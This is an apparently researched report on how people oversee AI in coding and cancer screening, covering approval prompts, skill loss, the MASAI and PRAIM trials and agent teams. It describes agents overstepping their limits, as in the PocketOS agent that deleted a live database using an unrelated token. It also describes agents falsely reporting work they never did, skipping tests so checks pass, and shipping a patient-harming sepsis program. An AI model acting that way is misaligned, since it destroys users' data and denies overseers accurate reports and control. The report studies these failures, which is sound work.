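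Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial control rooms in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to monitor the process and step in when it fails, but they get little practice at the skills they need to step in. An engineer usually has more time than a plant operator to work out what went wrong. But an alarm usually alerts the operator to a failure, while faulty code may run for months before anyone notices.

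Some engineers were not worried. They pointed out that programmers once managed a computer's memory by hand and now leave it to higher-level languages, without much harm. The comparison only partly holds, because the software that translates a higher-level language follows fixed rules, so programmers rarely need to check its output. An agent has to interpret ambiguous requests and may misread them. Another engineer argued that "getting rusty" matters only if programming goes back to how it was. That is a good argument about skills needed only to write code, but not about those needed to judge it.

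Some of the engineers occasionally solve a problem without Claude to stay in practice. A senior engineer said they could judge Claude's answers because they had learned to program the hard way, and that a beginner would need deliberate effort to avoid accepting whatever it produced.

### Learning a new library with AI

In a separate study, Anthropic tested how AI assistance affects people who are still learning. It recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several operations at once. After a warm-up, they had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Anthropic randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that could see their code and write the correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

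The engineers with AI scored 50 percent on average, and those without it scored 67 percent. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score without AI, though Anthropic's summary describes it as "17% lower". With so few participants, the true gap could be from about 4 to 30 points. The measured gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the skill closest to oversight. Anthropic suggests that the engineers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

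The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Several people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

Anthropic also watched recordings of the participants' screens and sorted 24 of those with AI by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
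| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69 percent, slightly better than the group without AI, while the other twelve averaged about 33 percent. So it may be possible to use AI and still learn. But participants chose their own approach, and people who ask good questions might learn more with or without an assistant. The groups are also tiny, and the highest score comes from two people. Anthropic doesn't claim that the approach caused the difference.

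The experiment involved about an hour of work and a quiz minutes later. It shows that people can complete a task with AI and understand less of it, but it did not test whether a year of such work makes them worse reviewers. It also concerns failure to learn new skills, while the best-known evidence on losing existing skills comes from endoscopists who worked with AI.

The customer support workers studied by Brynjolfsson and colleagues stayed faster when their AI was down, which suggests they had learned from it. They could read good replies to the same kinds of question day after day, while the engineers had one attempt at an unfamiliar problem. Anthropic had also encouraged the engineers to work as quickly as possible, as an employer might. A company that judges its junior engineers by how much code they finish gives them a reason to use the assistant in the ways associated with the lowest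 scores.

### Approving actions and interrupting them

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, such as editing a file or running a command. They could turn this off, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users did so more often. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns instead of 5. (A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.)

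Anthropic concludes that beginners check every step, while experienced users watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That may well be right, but users who turn off approvals can no longer reject an action beforehand and can only stop it by interrupting. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually comfortable with the agent from the start.

Users sometimes interrupt for reasons other than catching an error. Across all users, about 32 percent of interruptions were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, and 17 percent were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they corrected Claude or gave it missing context in about 3 percent of turns, but nobody counted how many turns needed either.

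The agent also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Like escalation in Garicano's hierarchy, this fails when the agent is confidently wrong, because it won't ask. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better agents do need less help, but Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so the figures don't rule out errors that neither Claude nor the user noticed.

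The requests for approval turned out to be a poor safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of them. That could be reasonable if nearly all the actions were safe, so Anthropic ran a test in which it replaced one request, partway through a session, with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the 1,053 paid professional testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent for people who had already seen 50 or more requests.

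The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than an engineer with a live database. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and the study supported a change the company was making to its product. An automated check now reviews actions by default on most plans. The check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the same test. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that the other 11 percent still get through.

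Adding human approval to the automated check would barely have helped, because the testers also missed nearly all the dangerous commands that the check missed. They rejected only six of those 116 commands, which would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Users gave more attention to plans. They rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed for carrying out a task. Some may only have wanted a different approach, so this isn't an error detection rate. A plan is a single decision about work the user knows and cares about, while the fiftieth request to run a command is easy to approve without checking. Engineers with limited attention probably use it better on plans than on individual commands.

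### Failures that users notice and failures they miss

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, examined what goes wrong after people delegate a task. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, many of them about coding, and used a language model to find complaints about how an agent had carried out its work. Excluding cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task, they found 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 types and seven groups.

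| Group | Share of reported failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted resources or stopping early | 29.0% | The agent repeats itself without making progress |
| Ignored instructions or plans | 26.8% | The user approves a plan and the agent does something else |
| False reports | 17.3% | The agent reports a change to a file that it never made |
| Wrong limits on its own authority | 15.7% | The agent takes a drastic step without asking |
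| Poor conduct toward the user | 6.8% | The agent gives in to the user despite contrary evidence |
| Exposed information | 2.5% | The agent reveals customers' names |
| Gaming the measure of success | 1.9% | Told to make failing tests pass, the agent has them skipped |

These shares don't measure how common the failures are. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 frequent users of AI agents and found no relation between how often a type of failure came up on Reddit and how many respondents had experienced it. Agents that gave in to the user accounted for 1.4 percent of the Reddit failures, yet 15 of the 17 respondents asked about this failure had seen it.

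The survey participants thought that the more serious a type of failure was, the harder it would be to notice. The correlation between the two ratings was −0.61 across the 23 types. Some of the worst types on both ratings were bypassing security controls, taking drastic steps without asking, and reporting work that the agent had not done. Participants considered it annoying but easy to notice when agents stopped too early or asked too many questions.

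Participants gave their opinions about short written scenarios, and nobody tested whether they could spot the failures. People who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than other participants did. Experience might help, but people can't report failures they overlooked, so the ratings from experience come disproportionately from cases that were easy to see.

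The most common remedy, at 36 percent, was to change the agent's instructions. People tended to check the work themselves after false reports and to restrict an agent's permissions after it exceeded its authority. One participant now always checks the work independently by reading the code changes instead of relying on the agent's summary. But one Reddit user, in the post that gave the paper its title, complained that supervising the agent took several times longer than doing the work by hand.

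### Half a million lines in eleven days

Coding agents can produce more changes than an engineer can read. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer used Claude to translate Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to about 64 copies of Claude running at once. The translation added about a million lines to the project, which would take a person a year of full-time work to read at 500 lines an hour.

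Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in the old code. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, and other copies of Claude worked out and wrote down how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both documents, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One copy of Claude translated each file, and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the changes but not the translator's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

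Sumner still did some of the coordination work, mostly by changing the rules the agents followed. Early on, several agents ran commands that set aside or discarded one another's unsaved work, so he had Claude forbid those commands in the instructions. When agents began writing long comments to justify dubious workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He preferred this to correcting the code by hand because a better rule also prevents similar mistakes later.

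The strongest check was Bun's existing tests. They make more than a million individual checks of what the program does, and they don't depend on the language it is written in. Sumner merged the new code only after every test had passed on all supported systems, and he confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any. Rust provided another check, because many of the memory errors that had occurred in the Zig version would prevent a Rust program from compiling.

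Sumner did well on at least three of the four tests of meaningful oversight. He had independent information from the software tests and the original program, he knew the code, and he could decide not to merge. He also read a lot of the new code beside the old, partly to check whether the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. The fourth test, the record of errors caught, is harder to judge. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did), and Bun's team fixed them all. Nineteen is few for a program of this size, but the count leaves out any errors that nobody has found.

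Many of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step ran in the version developers use for testing but was missing from the version meant for users. Another error came from a number that an agent had left in the code with a comment calling it temporary. It cut the number of long filenames that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded that. Neither the tests nor the AI reviewers caught the error. The reviewers were copies of the same model as the translators, so they may have overlooked some of the same things.

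Releasing the Rust version in stages gave the team another chance to find mistakes. Sumner first released it as a "canary", an early version for people willing to try it. Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025, then built it into Claude Code in June. Willison (2026) confirmed in July that Claude Code was running the Rust version, while Bun still offered it only as a canary. Bun's users could therefore choose whether to try it before the official release, but Claude Code's users were already running it, probably without knowing.

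Sumner works for Anthropic and used an unreleased Claude model, so the account also advertises his employer's product. The tests and the working program are still good evidence that one engineer can supervise a very large translation. But a translation is unusually easy to check because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers who build something new have to decide what counts as correct. If they let agents write both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both, so the tests will pass even though the program is wrong.

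### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage customers and bookings. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted its live database and the backups stored with it. The agent ran in the programming tool Cursor, reportedly with Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, but it found an access token that also worked on the live system at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

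PocketOS's Crane said the token had nothing to do with the agent's task and that Railway asked for no confirmation before the deletion, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Railway also kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, which Crane hadn't known. The latest backup PocketOS could recover was three months old, and Crane said the bookings and customer sign-ups made since then were gone.

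Reading the agent's code more carefully would not have prevented this. Watching the agent and interrupting it would not have worked either, because the magazine reported that it took nine seconds. Crane's complaint about the missing confirmation is fair, but Anthropic's test suggests that a confirmation is a weak safeguard if it looks like the other requests an engineer approves that day. An agent may also be able to answer the request itself by typing "DELETE" as instructed. A confirmation that goes to a person, appears only for drastic actions and looks different from routine requests would probably work better.

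Restricting the token would have been more reliable, because an agent can't delete a live database that its token doesn't cover. A separate backup would have limited the damage. Neither safeguard depends on an engineer paying attention at the right moment. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked what the company had changed, and a reply said that deleted volumes now had a two-day grace period. That gives people time to notice and reverse a mistake, which restores some of the control that PocketOS lost because the agent acted so quickly.

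Engineers could then review only the actions that they can't undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' actions on its public platform are irreversible, so an engineer would consider about eight requests for every thousand actions. But those eight would be hard to identify. Deleting a database is reversible if there is a recent backup somewhere else, and an engineer at PocketOS who believed there was one could have approved the deletion after careful thought.

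## Cancer screening: clinicians who read images alongside AI

The most dangerous mistakes in breast cancer screening tend to come to light, whereas faulty code can go unnoticed for months. If radiologists overlook a fast-growing tumor, the woman or her doctor will probably notice it before long, and a cancer registry records the diagnosis. An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear screening result and before the next round. Not every interval cancer is an error, because some of these tumors were invisible or absent at the time of screening. But *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites studies in which 20 to 30 percent of interval cancers already looked highly suspicious on the earlier image.

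### Two radiologists for each mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every screening mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in Germany. The two radiologists read the images independently, and if either finds something suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound.

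Most coordination work divides a job so that nobody does it twice. Double reading deliberately repeats the job, and the consensus conference settles the conflicts that result. If each reader finds a share *s* of the cancers and their misses are unrelated, together they find

1 − (1 − *s*)²

With *s* at 0.7, two readers would find 91 percent of cancers, 30 percent more than one reader. But a meta-analysis cited by Lång and colleagues found that double reading detects only 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. Screening programs like the German and Swedish ones find five or six per 1,000, so the second reader adds less than 10 percent. Presumably the cancers that one radiologist misses are often hard for the other to see too.

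The second reading isn't always independent. In the Skåne region of southern Sweden, the second radiologist can see the first one's verdict. Double reading also takes a lot of time in a specialty with too few doctors, which is the main reason screening programs are interested in AI.

### The MASAI trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, MASAI, a trial in Skåne, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The AI, a commercial system called Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists saw the score before reading the images, and for scores of 8 and above they then looked again with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The AI therefore did some of the coordination work by determining which women got a second reader, while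 radiologists still decided whom to recall.

Lång and colleagues report how the cancers were distributed among roughly the first 40,000 women in the AI group. The table leaves out 306 examinations that the AI failed to score.

| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists per examination | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
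| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

The second reader read the images of the 7 percent of women who had 85 percent of the cancers that screening found. In the lowest-risk group, a radiologist who reads 50 examinations an hour would need about 100 hours to find one cancer.

Two papers report the results for the whole trial. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) covers the results at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) covers the interval cancers after two years of follow-up. The counts come from these papers and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The number of false alarms is the number of recalls minus the number of cancers.

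| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, counting interval cancers as misses:

338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%

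Radiologists using AI found 29 percent more cancers, with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. This result is the closest thing in this field to an error detection rate.

The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive than the university's headline about fewer missed cases. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers in return for the reduced workload, and the trial narrowly met that standard. The trial shows that dropping most second readings did not do much harm, but it does not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

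Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have surfaced in that time. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case their treatment was needless. Of the 76, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

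### Using the AI's influence on purpose

Although designers of oversight usually try to stop a machine from swaying people, Lång and colleagues wanted the AI to sway the radiologists. They expected a low score to make readers less likely to recall healthy women, and a high score to make them look harder for cancer. They concluded that the scores caused no harmful automation bias, because the share of false alarms didn't rise. But that share doesn't measure the cancers a radiologist misses by trusting a low score too much. Those show up among the interval cancers, so the final results matter more.

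Radiologists also often overruled the AI. Their instructions were to recall every woman in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. In the interim analysis, the AI put 490 women in this category. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer, and cleared the other 301. This shows that they could overrule the AI in practice, but not that they were always right to, since some of the 301 may have had undetected cancer.

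All the figures describe radiologists and AI together, so they can't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught, or whether the triage, the scores or the marks accounted for most of the benefit. The trial used only one AI system and one reading unit, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of experience in breast imaging.

### Judging first in the German PRAIM study

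PRAIM followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose whether to use software from the company Vara. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It flagged the most suspicious ones only after the radiologist had judged them normal, with an alert that marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

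Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts. They changed their minds and accepted 1,077, and rejected the other 1,156. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were correct. Follow-up data should show this and give an error rate for the radiologists' decisions to overrule the AI.

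Unlike the alert, the "normal" tag was visible to radiologists before they read the images. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They still sent 8,032 tagged examinations to a consensus conference and recalled 1,905 of the women, 20 of whom had cancer. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than three for accepted alerts. In a simulation where nobody read the tagged examinations, the AI group's recall rate fell to 15 percent below the control group's, and its lead in cancer detection shrank only from 17.6 to 16.7 percent. A screening program could reasonably decide either way whether finding those 20 cancers justifies the readings and the false alarms.

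The overall comparison is weaker than MASAI's because examinations were not randomly assigned. Some radiologists read the "normal" cases in the AI software and switched to other software for the rest, partly because the other software had a better zoom function. The AI group therefore had fewer cancers to find. Before correction, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without it. After Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data to make the groups comparable, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7. The correction is sensible and held up in several checks, but it accounts for more than half of the reported benefit. Some of the researchers work for Vara.

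A third approach keeps the AI's assessment from the radiologists altogether. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI could send a case to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

| Study | What radiologists see before judging | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Risk score | Marks appear on suspicious areas if the score is 8 or higher |
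| PRAIM | "Normal" tag on low-risk examinations | An alert appears if a radiologist clears a high-risk examination |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Nothing from the AI | The AI can refer a case for discussion |

All three studies found more cancers with AI. They used different AI systems and different numbers of readers, so comparing their results can't show which order is best.

### Radiologists who get wrong advice

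Experiments can test the effect of bad advice directly, because researchers decide when the AI is wrong. In the best-known one, from 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI (reviewed in Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). The least experienced gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but they were still right only 46 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent when the suggestion was right. The radiologists saw the suggestion while forming their opinion, and the experiment did not show how they would have rated the same images alone.

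Explanations seem to do little to stop radiologists from following wrong AI suggestions. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) varied how much explanation 92 radiologists got for a suggestion, and in a second study tried to raise or lower their trust in AI beforehand. Radiologists followed both right and wrong suggestions under all these conditions. Training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a newer trial in which wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy.

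Later experiments have asked people for their own judgment first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people interpreting X-rays, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 points after incorrect feedback. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. On these figures, students would gain on average from any AI that was right more than about 42 percent of the time, although its errors would still make them less accurate. The harm from incorrect feedback was much smaller than in Dratsch's experiment. This is only weak evidence that forming an opinion first protects people from AI errors, because the studies differed in their tasks, participants and measures of harm.

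Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's output also doesn't ensure that clinicians look at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (June 2026), radiology residents explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the rating, some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An AI that agrees with a radiologist can therefore make both seem more reliable even if no one has examined the image again.

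### Polish endoscopists on days without AI

A clinician who works with AI for months may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen during the examination. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

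*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. After introducing the AI, the centers used it on some days and not on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

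The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 10.5). Advanced adenomas, the kind that matter most, stayed at about 0.06 per patient. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

The adenoma detection rate can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have them. Nobody knows how many patients had adenomas, so the rate doesn't measure how often doctors missed them. The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which lowers the rate, but more of them were men, which raises it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues estimate that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower. They couldn't fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown for more than a third of patients.

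The study also had no comparison group of centers that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the drop. Chance may explain part of it, because centers tend to fall back after an unusually good three months, just as support workers like Alibaba's tend to rebound after a bad month. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop was larger in centers with higher starting rates, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected, but chance could also produce this pattern.

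If AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Doctors with decades of practice are unlikely to lose a skill in three months. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks, and an earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes move around the screen less when AI is on. In a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, and consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong. The patients in the Polish study were examined with the AI off, so for them the shift would not have been harmless.

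### Attempts to find the same drop

The most direct follow-up so far, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It found no drop in how often they detected a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
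|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither they nor the experienced doctors performed significantly better or worse than before. The 95 percent interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, so the study rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate but not a somewhat smaller one.

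Both findings could be right. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also got no benefit from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it.

A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues also discuss, is closer to the Polish design because doctors worked with and without AI over the same period. Detection without AI held steady, and the doctors who were already good at it improved, though practice over three years could have hidden a loss. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that Polish doctors who had trained with AI did better afterwards. The junior engineers, by contrast,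 learned less about a new library when they had an AI assistant. Their assistant could do the whole task for them, whereas an AI that marks a polyp shows a trainee where to look.

Replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, Budzyń and two coauthors described their study as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result. They also pointed out that doctors in many trials alternate between examinations with and without AI, so these trials exaggerate AI's benefit if using it makes doctors worse without it. A meta-analysis of 20 trials puts that benefit at 8.1 percentage points. In the extreme case where every control group had the full drop seen in the Polish study, the benefit would be only about 2 points.

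A large American study makes that extreme case unlikely. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a comparison of 42 randomly selected veterans' hospitals and clinics that received AI devices with 97 controls, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Adenoma detection rose with AI at all skill levels. The control doctors worked at different sites, so using AI on other days could hardly have worsened their performance. The study did not measure how well doctors perform when the AI fails.

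Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track each doctor's performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. That seems worthwhile even if the Polish result was a fluke, because a hospital that never measures unaided performance could not tell whether it was getting worse.

### Features that office work lacks

Radiologists always have the mammogram itself, which gives them independent information that a manager who reads only an AI's memo lacks. MASAI suggests that not every case needs a second independent person, since the results held up when most women had only one reader. A company could likewise have two people check only its riskiest payments. It could also ask a manager to decide on a payment before seeing the AI's recommendation, as in PRAIM, though this would take up some of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

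Clinicians who screen images also answer the same narrow question repeatedly. AI has been less useful to physicians when the question is open. Sánchez found only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which physicians scored 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. Making the final decision did not help these physicians, who evidently did not use much of the model's good advice. Matching an invoice to an order is a narrow task like reading a mammogram, but reviewing a budget or a job description is more like open-ended diagnosis.

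The radiologists' organizations supported their authority to overrule the AI. The radiologists cleared most of the women in MASAI's top risk category and rejected more than half of PRAIM's alerts. The consensus conference gave them a routine place to disagree with one another, whereas a finance manager who overrules an AI usually does so alone.

Known error rates are the hardest feature of cancer screening to copy. Even with 106,000 women and two years of follow-up, MASAI could not establish whether AI raises or lowers the number of interval cancers. Error rates also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a 2026 study of Google's system in the British health service, tested it on 115,973 past mammograms, but running it at 12 working sites showed that its thresholds would have to be reset. A company that reviews a few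 hundred documents a month has too few cases to learn much from the errors it happens to find, so it would have to plant some. For certain decisions, it would never discover its errors. A woman whose cancer the radiologists missed will probably return to the health system as a patient, but an applicant whom an AI wrongly screened out goes to work somewhere else, and the company has no record of the mistake.

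## Teams in which AI agents coordinate one another

In a team of AI agents, the agents do most of the coordination work as well as the tasks. The person in charge may therefore see only the finished product and a message describing it, whereas a radiologist who works with AI still sees the mammogram.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built software teams from one coordinating agent and eight coding agents. The coordinating agent read the assignment and the existing files, split the job into eight modules, and gave each module to a coding agent with instructions. In some versions, agents also reviewed each module before its coder could mark it finished. The agents couldn't see one another's reasoning, so they could share what they learned only through messages or files in a shared folder. People wrote the assignment, chose the roles and permissions, and received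 the program at the end, while software divided the tasks, passed on the information and combined the results.

A misunderstanding can pass through many agents in such a team. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows from management theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a subordinate follows without thinking about them. If one agent passes a slightly wrong instruction to another, which passes it to a third, each recipient may comply because the instruction breaks no explicit rule.

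### A problem that belonged to no one

One assignment was a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to no more than $1,000.

No program could both keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient and catch 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients. An average of $1,000 covers at most 14 treatments, which leaves at least half the cases untreated. Catching 27 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient. The agents knew both goals and worked without human input, so they had to choose how many deaths to accept to save money. In a hospital, that choice would surely count toward the decision floor.

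Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models and compared the teams with a single agent doing the whole job. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. But when the agents built a news recommender and had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing the model alone, or by testing a team on some other task.

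Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. (Human managers may do something similar when they think of an AI as an employee.) The researchers had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did each of these less often than single agents. The researchers then estimated how much safer each arrangement was than the basic team, before and after controlling for the three behaviors. If the behaviors explain an arrangement's advantage, controlling for them should shrink it toward zero.

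| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in points | After controlling for the three behaviors | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The 84 percent probably overstates how well the explanation works. Testing and discovery by themselves account for only 30 percent of the single agent's advantage. Most of the rest comes from whether an agent tried to fix the problem, which is very close to the outcome itself. The model that labeled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence for them. On the recommender, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only with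 Opus 4.7.

### A safety lead, a document and more discussion

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. It had to make sure the complete program was safe, and it could change any file to do so. The safety document was a set of requirements that the coordinating agent wrote before dividing the work. Using both brought the sepsis teams up to the single agent's level and worked nearly as well on the recommender, except with Opus 4.6. The safety lead alone was the next most reliable remedy, though its results were uneven with two of the models.

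The document alone gave a modest and inconsistent improvement. It didn't lead agents to test the program more often, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own modules.

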